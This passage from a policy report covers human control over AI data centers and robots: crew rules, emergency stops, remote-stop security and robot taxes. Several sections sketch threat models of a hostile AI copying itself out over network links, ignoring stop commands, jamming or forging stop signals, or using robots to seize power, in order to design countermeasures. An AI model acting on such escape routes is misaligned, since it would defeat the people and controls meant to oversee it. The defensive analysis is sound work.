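Pilots' unions welcomed the decision. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues that automation can help two pilots but cannot replace one of them. The European Cockpit Association warned that the motives for smaller crews remain. Airbus promised "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command," which does not rule out flying with only one pilot. The unions have jobs to protect, and Airbus sells planes to airlines that want to spend less on crews, so EASA's finding is better evidence than either side's statements.

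### What people add

People can deal with faults that nobody planned for. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. They had no procedure for this, but with help from an off-duty instructor who happened to be aboard, they steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

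Nuclear law also requires people to make some judgments. According to the eCFR, a plant may depart from its license conditions in an emergency if nothing else would protect the public, but a senior operator or, at self-reliant plants, a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. An individual license makes a particular person answerable. Operators who know they could lose their careers have a reason to refuse a dangerous order from their employer.

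Public trust probably matters too. Unlike a remote operator, a pilot faces the same danger as the passengers. But sharing the danger doesn't guarantee good conduct, and a second person is a useful check only if the first can't shut them out. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

### How automation weakens the people who watch it

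As machines become more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over from them. If a machine needs an operator to take over once every 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will do so about every five and a half years. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, most operators will never have to take over.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. One pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain had been resting nearby, as one pilot would under the plan EASA studied. He returned about a minute and a half later, but none of the three recognized the stall in time. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people aboard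 died.

Operators can also stop paying attention. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had formally met its staffing requirement, but in 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

Simulators and regular drills help counter the loss of skill. They help less when faulty instruments give the crew wrong information, because the crew may then confidently do the wrong thing, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

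### A crew rule for data centers

A law for AI data centers could borrow from both industries. For any site able to draw more than 20 megawatts, the threshold in the moratorium bill, it might say the following:

1. Four licensed operators must be on site at all times, with at least one at the power controls. Remote staff do not count.
2. Any operator may cut the power without asking the owner. Restoring it requires two operators and the regulator's consent.
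3. The crew must be able to disconnect the grid, generators and batteries by hand and padlock the switches open.
4. The crew must have its own meters for power and network traffic, wired separately from the site's computers.
5. If the meters fail and the crew cannot restore them within an hour, it must shut the site down.
6. The regulator must examine operators itself and watch them cut the power in regular drills.
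7. The owner may not reduce the crew because automation has improved.

Each operator must be able to cut the power alone, because otherwise a colleague loyal to the owner could prevent a shutdown. Requiring two people to restore power would make it harder for that colleague to reverse a shutdown.

Without the final clause, the rule would probably not last. The NRC and the 1981 task force accepted smaller crews because machines had taken over some of the work, and a data-center regulator could do the same. As with driverless trucks, the law would need to state that its purpose is human control as well as safety.

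### What the crew would cost

A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise that to about five. The NRC similarly expects owners of conventional reactors to have enough licensed staff for five shift rotations. A crew of four therefore takes 20 employees, who would cost $4 million a year at $200,000 each.

A 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. At $30,000 apiece, the chips would cost $2.1 billion.

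| Size of site | Cost of chips | Yearly cost of crew | Crew as a share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | $430 million | $4 million | 0.9% |
| 100 megawatts | $2.1 billion | $4 million | 0.2% |
| 1,000 megawatts | $21 billion | $4 million | 0.02% |

Even if simulators and examinations doubled the yearly cost of the crew, a 100-megawatt site would spend about 2 percent of the price of its chips on the crew over five years. The share would be smaller if the total also included buildings, networks and power equipment. Owners of large sites could not credibly claim that the rule would ruin them, though it would be a heavier burden for a 20-megawatt site.

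Mistaken shutdowns could cost as much as the crew. If the chips are useful for five years, each idle day at a 100-megawatt site wastes about $1.2 million of their purchase price, plus whatever profit the owner would have made. Three or four lost days a year would roughly match the crew's pay. Owners would push operators to hesitate before shutting down, so a regulator would have to protect operators who did so by honest mistake.

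### Whether the crew could see the danger and stop it

A reactor in trouble usually gets too hot, loses water or releases radiation, and instruments can measure all of these. A data center running a dangerous AI may look normal, because its chips draw much the same power whether the AI is designing a medicine or a weapon. The crew would have to see what jobs were running and who had approved them, and that information comes from the site's own software. If an AI summarized the logs for them, they would be relying on the kind of system they were supposed to check.

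Separate meters would still reveal some things, such as an unexplained rise in outgoing traffic, which might mean that an AI was copying itself elsewhere. But the crew might have very little time to respond, because a one-terabyte model could be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, copying would take about 22 hours. A site that only trains models could probably accept that limit, but one that serves millions of customers might not. The NRC let NuScale do without a shift technical advisor partly because operators would have time to get help, and a data center's designers could also give its crew more time by limiting the connection's speed.

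Cutting grid power alone does not shut down a data center, because its batteries take over at once and its generators start automatically. Software often controls the switches for the grid, batteries and generators. A button that only sent this software a shutdown request would be useless against an AI that controlled the software. The crew needs switches that it can open by hand and lock, and regular drills would show whether the switches work.

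Shutting down one site might not be enough if the AI is also running elsewhere. Suppose it is running at ten data centers, and each crew has a 95 percent chance of cutting the power when it should. If the crews act independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. An order from the regulator to every crew would improve those odds, as long as the AI could not block or forge it.

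## Machinery safety law and mandatory emergency stops

Safety law requires manufacturers to fit most industrial machines with a red stop button. Europe has required emergency stops since its first machinery directive in 1989. Anyone nearby can press the button to stop that machine, and unlike a reactor operator, they don't need a license.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including robots. It exempts information technology equipment that falls under the EU's electrical or radio rules, so it applies to a robot that repairs a data center's servers but not to the servers themselves.

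### Who checks a new robot

Manufacturers check most machines themselves. They assess the risks, design the machine to remove or reduce them, compile technical documents and attach the CE mark to declare that the machine meets EU law. A company that builds machines for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a plant that made robots and kept all of them would have to meet the same requirements.

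Only six categories of equipment require certification by an outside body. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover systems that use machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour." For these two, the outside body assesses only the machine's protective system.

Suppose a learned model plans a humanoid robot's work and controls its hands, but an ordinary sensor and safety circuit stop the robot when somebody comes too close. The maker could certify the whole robot itself, and no outside body would have to examine the planning model, which is the part a regulator worried about an AI takeover would most want to see. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale would count.

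Control systems with self-evolving behavior must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The machine may not adopt unsafe settings as it learns. It must be able to store data on its safety decisions for one year and logs of its safety software for five years. The limit on tasks may barely restrict a general-purpose robot, since its maker would presumably define the task very broadly.

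### The emergency stop and the remote supervisor

An emergency stop must be easy to see and reach, and must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. It must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. It must work in every operating mode and, where machines work together, must also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The regulation exempts hand-held tools and machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, adds that the stop must override all the machine's other functions.

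Autonomous mobile machines must also, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive alerts and start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, such as through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

That last requirement resembles a staffing rule but is much weaker, because the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously and the regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. With a limit of 50 robots per supervisor, a million robots working around the clock would need 20,000 supervisors on duty at any time, or about 100,000 employees at five per post. If those employees refused to supervise, robots that obeyed the rule would stop.

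### What changed in 2026

Robots with AI in their safety systems were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) complained that this overlap created confusing requirements. In July 2026 the EU removed most of the AI Act's direct control over machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

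KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date, which is still January 20, 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. New robots could therefore be on sale for about 18 months before the AI requirements apply. The Council of the EU's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers digitalization and common technical specifications.

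### Why a walking robot is harder to stop

Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. The descriptions below follow *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, a set of online notes.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Fixed arm | Walking robot | Depends on the robot's control software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes halt the joints | Falls | No |
| 1 | Cut after a controlled stop | Slows down, then loses power | Could kneel or sit first | Until the power goes off |
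| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position | Stands and keeps balancing | Throughout |

ISO 13850 accepts only categories 0 and 1 as emergency stops. Either works well for an arm bolted to the floor. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lets the owner of a robot arm choose between cutting power to its motors at once (category 0) and slowing the arm first (category 1).

Cutting the power to a 150-pound humanoid robot can make it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. If a robot of height L topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration. For a 1.7-meter robot, that is about 7 meters per second, or 16 miles per hour.

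Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of the company's four-legged robot to assume that a controlled stop takes up to about a meter on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes.

A robot that kneels before losing power avoids a fall, but it relies on its own software to keep its balance for those few seconds. This makes sense if a person has walked into its path, but much less if the software itself is the danger, because a hostile AI could ignore the request to kneel. Some industrial drives have a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, even if the machine hasn't slowed down. A law concerned with dangerous AI could require walking robots to have a similar timer that the robot's main computer cannot change.

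Existing standards mostly don't address this problem. The revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, published in February 2025, treats the robot as an incomplete machine and does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025). BSI points out that this standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and that the standard for service robots excludes industrial settings. A survey by Fraunhofer IPA (2025) also found gaps in how existing standards cover humanoids. IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when it stands still.

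ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. In March 2026 DIN listed the start of a project to adopt it in Europe. Meanwhile, manufacturers can still sell humanoids there if they show in their own risk assessments that the robots meet the law's general requirements. The finished standard could speed up sales, because buyers and insurers would have a shared set of tests to rely on.

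### Workplace safety in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and does not approve machines before sale. It has no standard for robots, so its inspectors rely on general rules about guarding machines and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. Industry standards can help show that a hazard is recognized. One set of standards, for industrial mobile robots, added a part on users' responsibilities in 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). If an employer refuses to remove an imminent danger, OSHA must ask a federal court to intervene.

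An American rule requires workers to disconnect a machine from its energy supply before servicing it if it could start unexpectedly. They usually do this by putting their own padlocks on the switch. Pressing an emergency stop button is not enough, because the button may only send a signal to the control system. Normally, only the worker who attached a padlock may remove it. A data-center crew could use the same method against a hostile AI, although a robot could defeat it by cutting the lock.

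US workers may also refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, if there is no time to get an inspection and the employer won't fix the problem. This right covers danger to the workers themselves, so it would probably not protect a technician who refused to repair a server because of what its AI might do to other people. A lights-out factory may have nobody on the floor to refuse a task or attach a padlock.

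### Laws that require a way to shut down AI

California came close to requiring an off switch for AI models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

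The bill would also have required data-center operators to be able to shut down the resources used by any customer who bought enough computing power to train such a model. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build a shutdown capability.

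As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version replaced this with a weaker requirement to have a risk-management policy. The act's main purpose is to protect computing from regulation. It requires government limits on the lawful private use of computing resources to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which would give data-center owners grounds to challenge a town's moratorium.

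Texas requires a kind of off switch for data centers to deal with power shortages. Under SB 6, a 2025 law, most sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the grid after that year must be equipped so that their demand can be cut during a shortage. To stop the AI as well, the law would have to cover the site's generators and batteries, which could otherwise keep it running.

In Europe, the 2026 amendment should lead to a new stop requirement for some robots. The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over include one on human oversight, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar. The new requirement will apply only where the AI is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, and counts as high-risk under the AI Act. It would not require a way to stop many machines at once.

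### What regulators could do with their powers

European authorities have much more power over machines than Congress or most states have over AI. They can order a manufacturer to fix a dangerous robot and, if it doesn't, ban sales or recall those already sold. They can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Other EU countries must then take similar measures, unless one of them or the Commission objects and the Commission finds the original decision unjustified.

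However, the regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. An authority could act because a robot might crush someone, but not because it might replace a million workers. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to make employers less dependent on human labor, which safety certification alone would not address. They recommend policies for the economic effects as well as mandatory testing and certification.

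Safety law also covers each model separately, however many copies the manufacturer makes. Doosan's manual lists the chance of a dangerous failure in its arm's emergency stop as 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 4,000 years of continuous use. If the 80 million US robots that Plan A allows in 2032 had equally reliable stops and ran continuously, the emergency stops on about 20,000 of them would fail each year. That may be acceptable for preventing accidents, because a failed button does harm only if someone needs it before it is repaired. It would be a bigger problem for a government trying to stop every robot at once.

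The European Commission could tighten the rules for humanoids without a new law by adding them to the list of machines that an outside body must certify. It would have to find that they pose a serious potential risk and show a further problem, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology, and humanoids probably qualify on both counts. At a meeting in April 2026, stakeholders asked the Commission whether a study of accidents and market data might change the list (European Commission, 2026).

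Certification would delay new models but hardly limit how many robots a company could make. If it cost $1 million per model, it would add only $20 to the price of each robot in a run of 50,000. For certification to limit the pace of production, lawmakers would have to cap the number of robots each certificate covers.

An EU country might also struggle to set such a cap by itself. It cannot block compliant machines for reasons that the Machinery Regulation already covers, such as safety. If it argued that the cap's purpose was human leverage rather than safety, the EU's general rules on free trade between members would still apply. It has more freedom to set rules that protect workers while they use machines. Those rules might include a minimum number of people per robot, if the government could justify it as protection for those workers.

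### Whether a remote stop would make robots less secure

Nobody could stop millions of robots by pressing a button on each one. A remote stop would be much faster, but criminals or a hostile government could also use it. Someone who stole its digital key might halt a country's warehouses, farms and hospital robots during a crisis. RAND's researchers worry about attackers hijacking robots, and a badly designed remote stop would give attackers another way to gain access.

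Engineers can limit the damage an attacker could do by allowing the remote channel only to stop the robot. A separate receiver could cut power to the motors but not send commands to the main computer. An attacker who broke into the receiver could stop work but not steer the robots. The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function is riskier in this respect because it also lets a remote person start and move machines.

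The key could be divided among several people. Suppose five officials each hold one part, and any three can order a stop. If each part has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000. If each official is unreachable 10 percent of the time, the stop is unavailable less than 1 percent of the time. With a single official holding the whole key, the risk of theft would be 1 percent and the stop would be unavailable 10 percent of the time. But the calculation fails if one flaw exposes all five parts, or if an AI can imitate the officials' orders.

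A hostile AI could also try to block the stop signal. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. Jamming the signal then stops the robot, but this also lets anyone with a radio jammer stop it.

The right time limit depends on whether signal loss or a hostile AI is the greater danger. If robots renewed a 24-hour permission every few minutes, a jammer would have to block the signal for almost a day to stop them, and an ordinary network failure would rarely stop them. But a robot controlled by a hostile AI could keep working for a day after officials stopped renewing its permission. To stop it sooner, people would have to use buttons on the robot or switches in the building.

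A robot with capable hands might remove another robot's receiver. Manufacturers could make this harder by building the receiver into the circuits that drive the motors, so that removing it would disable the robot. This would not help with robots built in a factory that an AI controlled, because the AI could leave the receivers out.

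## Robot taxes and tax breaks for automation

A robot tax would make each machine more expensive without limiting how many owners could buy. Most governments instead help companies pay for automation. In 2017, South Korea announced that it would reduce a tax break for automation, which many reports wrongly describe as the world's first robot tax.

### South Korea's smaller tax break

From 2002, South Korean companies could subtract part of the cost of automated equipment from their tax bills. In 2018 the government cut this credit from 3 to 1 percent of the price for large firms and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones, but left it at 7 percent for small firms. In the Korea Times article *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, Yoon (2017) called the planned cut a first move that might help slow automation. But Braun (2026) says in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* that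 the aim was to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete.

Braun and four coauthors used the cut to study how a robot tax might work. After it took effect, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year relative to the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, industries with more affected firms cut back more. Employment did not change measurably on average. Affected firms with easy access to money hired about 4 percent more people, while those short of money invested less and did not hire more people. In a discussion-paper version, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues said that employment rose at affected firms in general, which the dissertation does not support.

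A 30 percent fall is a very large response to a 2 percent change in price. It is possible, since Braun cites an American study in which a tax break worth roughly 1 percent of the price raised investment by 10 to 17 percent. But the Korean government also reduced research credits for large firms and raised the tax rate on the most profitable ones. Robot installations had already begun to fall in 2017, when companies had good reason to buy early and claim the old credit. The reduced credit probably contributed to the fall, but the study may overstate its effect.

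Korea kept its lead in automation after the cut. In 2021 its manufacturers had 1,000 robots for every 10,000 employees, more than in any other country. The government has since made its tax credits more generous. According to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*, the basic investment credit is now 1 percent for large firms, 5 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones. Investments in strategic technologies such as semiconductors get at least 15 percent until the end of 2029, so Korea now gives its largest subsidies to an industry that AI growth depends on.

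### Europe's refusal and America's write-offs

The European Parliament rejected a proposed tax on robot owners in 2017, as the economist Adachi notes in a study of robots and American workers.

The United States has moved further toward subsidizing machines. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits over several years. In 2025 Congress let them deduct it all at once again. The total deduction is the same, but a company gains by getting the money sooner. On a $100,000 robot, at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, an immediate deduction saves $21,000. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $19,100 today at 5 percent interest. The difference is about 2 percent of the robot's price, about as much as Korea cut from its tax break for larger firms.

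### Proposals in Congress

In an October 2025 report, Senator Sanders's staff on the Senate's health and labor committee proposed a robot tax on large companies that replace workers with machines. The revenue would help the displaced workers.

Sanders went much further in June 2026. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts give half of their stock to the government, according to Reason's hostile article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The bill also covers companies that develop or make advanced robots. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent of its value each year. That is about $1,000 per American a year, not a month as the article's headline states.

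A House bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Its sponsors are Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs (Common Dreams, *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*). The revenue would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar argues that the tax would bring in more money as AI use grew, even if employers fired people before AI companies made a profit (Common Dreams, *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*).

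Senator Elizabeth Warren prefers a tax on the energy that data centers use, with larger sites paying more. Jacobs also reports, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed taxes linked to automated labor. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists other options, including taxes on chips, data, robotaxis and the receipts of robot companies.

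These proposals would mainly raise and share money. Casar's jobs program would keep people employed, but a strike by its builders and child-care workers would not stop any AI system. The program would also need AI use to stay high to pay them. Sanders's bill could give people more control, because a federal commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors to each company's board. Whatever the tax rate, the commission could press a robot maker to slow down. Like the moratorium, though, the bill would give that power to the government rather than to workers.

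### Why US tax law favors machines

The leading study of this bias is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). Brown reports for MIT's business school that they estimate US taxes have taken an average of about 25 percent of labor income over the last few decades. The average rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to about 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* puts the labor rate above 28.5 percent.

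Suppose a person would do a job for $75 of take-home pay. With a 25 percent tax, the employer has to pay $100. A machine that does the job for $95, including $5 of tax, is cheaper for the employer, but making and running it uses $90 of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $75.

In the study's model, firms assign each task to people or to equipment. The tasks that are barely worth automating matter most, because automating them saves firms very little but still displaces workers. Acemoglu and his coauthors calculate that the best mix of labor and capital taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. That mix would make a separate robot tax unnecessary. If Congress can't achieve it, they recommend an additional tax on automation to offset some of the tax code's bias toward automation. They also suggest scaling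 back immediate write-offs, which Congress instead expanded in 2025.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the study ignores the other useful work cashiers can do when self-checkout machines replace them. How quickly they find such work is an empirical question, and it could take longer if AI learned to do most of the alternative jobs too.

### Why the best robot tax may fall to zero

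Economists usually advise against taxing the machines that firms use in production. They say a government that wants to help poorer people should let firms produce as efficiently as they can, then tax incomes and share out the money. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) found an exception.

Their model has two kinds of worker. Robots replace routine workers and make the others more productive, so cheaper robots widen the wage gap. The government can see people's incomes but not their hourly wages or hours. This limits how generous it can be to low earners, because a highly paid person could work fewer hours, earn the same income as a routine worker and collect the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes working less to collect benefits less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more.

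People in the model choose an occupation when they start work and can never change it, so the tax helps older workers who are already in routine jobs. Younger people can choose non-routine work, and the government does better to encourage that than to protect routine jobs. Once the older workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero.

| Decade starting | Best robot tax | If robots get cheaper as fast as computers did in 1995–2015 |
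|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2038 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Later | 0% | 0% |

The overall benefit is small, equal to a 0.21 percent rise in everyone's consumption. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2 percent, and the better-paid workers of their generation lose about as much. The plan would also be hard to keep to, because in 2050 there would again be older workers in declining occupations, and the government would be tempted to bring the tax back.

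Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar result with fewer assumptions. They allow for many kinds of worker, compare economies at a single point in time and derive the best tax from a few measurable quantities, chiefly how much robots change wages at each level of pay. They estimate the best rate at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The rate is small because the income tax can already do much of the redistribution, and the lost output from a higher robot tax would soon outweigh the gain in equality. Rebelo and his coauthors note that under certain conditions this rate, too, falls as automation progresses.

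None of these models includes danger from AI. Rebelo and his coauthors also assume that there will always be jobs robots can't do, which people worried about self-sufficient AI doubt. A safety tax would charge owners for the risk each extra robot adds, and that risk probably grows as robots become cheaper and more capable. The tax might therefore have to rise over the same decades in which these economists would phase out theirs.

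### How long a tax would delay robots

Suppose the cost of robot labor falls by 20 percent a year. A tax at rate τ means that this cost has to fall further before robots undercut people, which takes an extra

ln(1 + τ) / ln(1.25)

years. The 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, the share of the cost that remains after a year. A 10 percent tax buys about five months. The 5.1 percent rate in Rebelo's model buys less than three months, and a change the size of Korea's buys about five weeks. To delay robots by five years, the tax would have to be 205 percent.

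| | Cost falls 10% a year | Cost falls 20% a year | Cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from a 10% tax | 11 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Tax for a 1-year delay | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| Tax for a 5-year delay | 69% | 205% | 1,186% |
| Tax for a 10-year delay | 187% | 831% | 16,438% |

A constant tax delays automation but doesn't slow it once it starts. If the cost of automation falls by 20 percent a year before tax, the government would have to keep raising the tax rate, from zero to 225 percent over ten years, to make the cost including tax fall by only 10 percent a year.

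A flat charge for each hour of robot work would stay effective longer than a percentage tax, which shrinks as robots get cheaper. If a person costs $30 an hour, a flat charge of about $20 would also add five years before robots became cheaper than that person. With a charge of $30 or more, robots would never undercut that person on cost, though an employer might still want them because they were faster or could work in dangerous places.

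The formula leaves out several things that could change the delay a good deal:

- A tax on the purchase price misses electricity, repairs and installation. If the robot itself is a third of the cost of robot labor, a 10 percent tax buys less than two months.
- Makers learn to build cheaper robots partly by building more of them. A tax that reduced sales could slow the fall in costs, so the delay would be longer.
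- Wages can change. If displaced workers accepted lower pay, robots would take longer to undercut them.
- Price may not be what holds robots back. If they can't yet do a job at all, as Lee thinks is true of much manual work, a tax delays nothing until they can.

Korea's experience suggests firms may also respond much more strongly than the formula implies. If installations were growing by 20 percent a year, a five-week delay would reduce them by only about 2 percent, far less than the fall Braun found. Many Korean firms may have seen little difference between buying robots and not buying them, so a small change in price put them off.

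Like Plan A's permits, a tax would hardly deter owners of AI data centers from replacing their technicians with robots. Even at the 205 percent rate, the tax on 300 robots costing $30,000 each would be $18 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price of a million H100s.

### Taxes compared with quotas

Instead of taxing robots, a government could cap their number, as the tradable permits in Plan A would. A tax fixes the price and leaves the number of robots uncertain, while a quota does the opposite. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which is better when officials don't know how much firms will value the thing being limited.

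Suppose officials want 10 million robots and set a tax they expect to produce that number. Then better software makes every robot worth $50,000 more to its owner. If each extra million robots lowers the value of the next robot by $10,000, firms will buy 5 million more than officials planned. Under a quota, the number would stay at 10 million and the price of a permit would rise by $50,000.

Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let c be how fast the value of another robot falls as their number grows, and b how fast the harm from another robot rises. If σ² is the variance of officials' errors about what robots are worth, the expected advantage of the tax over the quota is

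σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The tax is better when c is larger than b, because a rigid quota would then block many valuable robots to prevent little harm. The quota is better when b is larger. If 10 million robots are fairly safe but an AI could use 12 million to seize power, the extra 5 million would be a disaster, and the higher permit price would be minor by comparison. When harm rises steeply past a threshold that officials can't locate exactly, a quota set well below it is safer than a tax.

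This argument is weaker if officials know almost nothing about where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 million and 100 million robots, each extra million in that range adds about a 1 percent chance of crossing it. Expected harm then rises at a constant rate, so b is zero and the tax is the better choice under the formula. Supporters of a quota therefore need some evidence about how many robots would be dangerous, such as an estimate of how many it would take to run a power grid and the data centers that depend on it.

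Officials could also make the tax rise automatically with the number of robots. If it rose steeply enough, it would work almost like a quota, and firms would know in advance what they would have to pay.

### What a tax office would count as a robot

A robot tax, like the restrictions discussed earlier, needs a definition of "robot", and the tax gives every buyer a reason to exploit gaps in that definition. The international standard that Braun cites covers reprogrammable machines that can handle objects and move along at least three axes. Adachi points out that this excludes other automation equipment, including robot vacuum cleaners. Rebelo and his coauthors use "robot" for anything that replaces routine workers and helps other workers, which would include much office software. A tax based on the standard would miss many of the machines in their model.

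Sellers could also move part of the price to something the tax doesn't cover. At 205 percent, the tax on a $30,000 robot is $61,500. If the maker charged $5,000 for the robot and $25,000 for its software, the tax would fall to $10,250. Taxing each hour a robot works would prevent this, but the tax office would need reliable records of what each robot did.

Taxing companies for the workers they replace, as Sanders's staff proposed, avoids the need to define a robot but requires proof that a machine took someone's job. A new company that opened a lights-out factory might owe nothing because it had replaced none of its own workers, while an older competitor paid for every worker it let go. A tax on tokens would be easier to calculate, at least for AI sold over the internet. But tokens from a model running on board a robot might go unreported, and a developer could redesign a model to do the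 same work with fewer tokens.

Korea's approach was simpler to administer. The government already had a list of equipment that qualified for the credit, and firms had to identify their own purchases to claim it. The government could therefore discourage automation by reducing the credit, without relying on firms to report taxable robots. The effect is limited because the government can't reduce a credit below zero. Ending immediate write-offs in the US would be just as easy but would also make tractors and medical scanners more expensive.

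### Moving production abroad

A tax on robots in one country does not apply to goods that robots make elsewhere. ITIF, a think tank that favors faster automation, warns in *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) that Korean labor costs have risen faster than productivity while Chinese producers expand and upgrade their technology. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* objects that taxing AI use or automation would make productive technology more expensive to adopt. Supporters of a safety tax want that effect, but they still have to worry that companies will put the robots in other countries instead.

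A small tax probably wouldn't drive many factories away. If robots account for 5 percent of the cost of making a car, a 10 percent tax on robots raises that cost by half a percent. The 205 percent tax needed for a five-year delay raises it by about 10 percent, which could well decide where a company builds its next plant. Braun's data cover robots and companies inside Korea, so they can't show whether the Korean cut drove factories away. A firm that put its new robots in a foreign factory would look the same in the data as one that bought none.

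A government could charge imports for the robot work used to make them, much as the EU has begun to charge some imports for their carbon emissions. But customs officers would need to know how many hours robots had worked in factories they couldn't inspect. A national tax could delay the use of robots without sending jobs abroad in work that has to be done where the customers are, such as building houses and repairing power lines.

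## China's automated factories and the limits of acting alone

If one country taxed or limited robots, much of the work could move to China. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). A country that held back alone could also end up much weaker than a rival that kept going, which might be a bigger problem than losing factories.

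### How far China has automated

The federation puts the number of industrial robots in use worldwide at 5 million. In its previous yearly report, it counted just over 2 million in China at the end of 2024. Adding the robots installed in 2025, and ignoring any that factories scrapped, gives China at most 2.4 million, a little under half of the world total.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Per million people |
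|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 250 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 110 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 290 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 580 |
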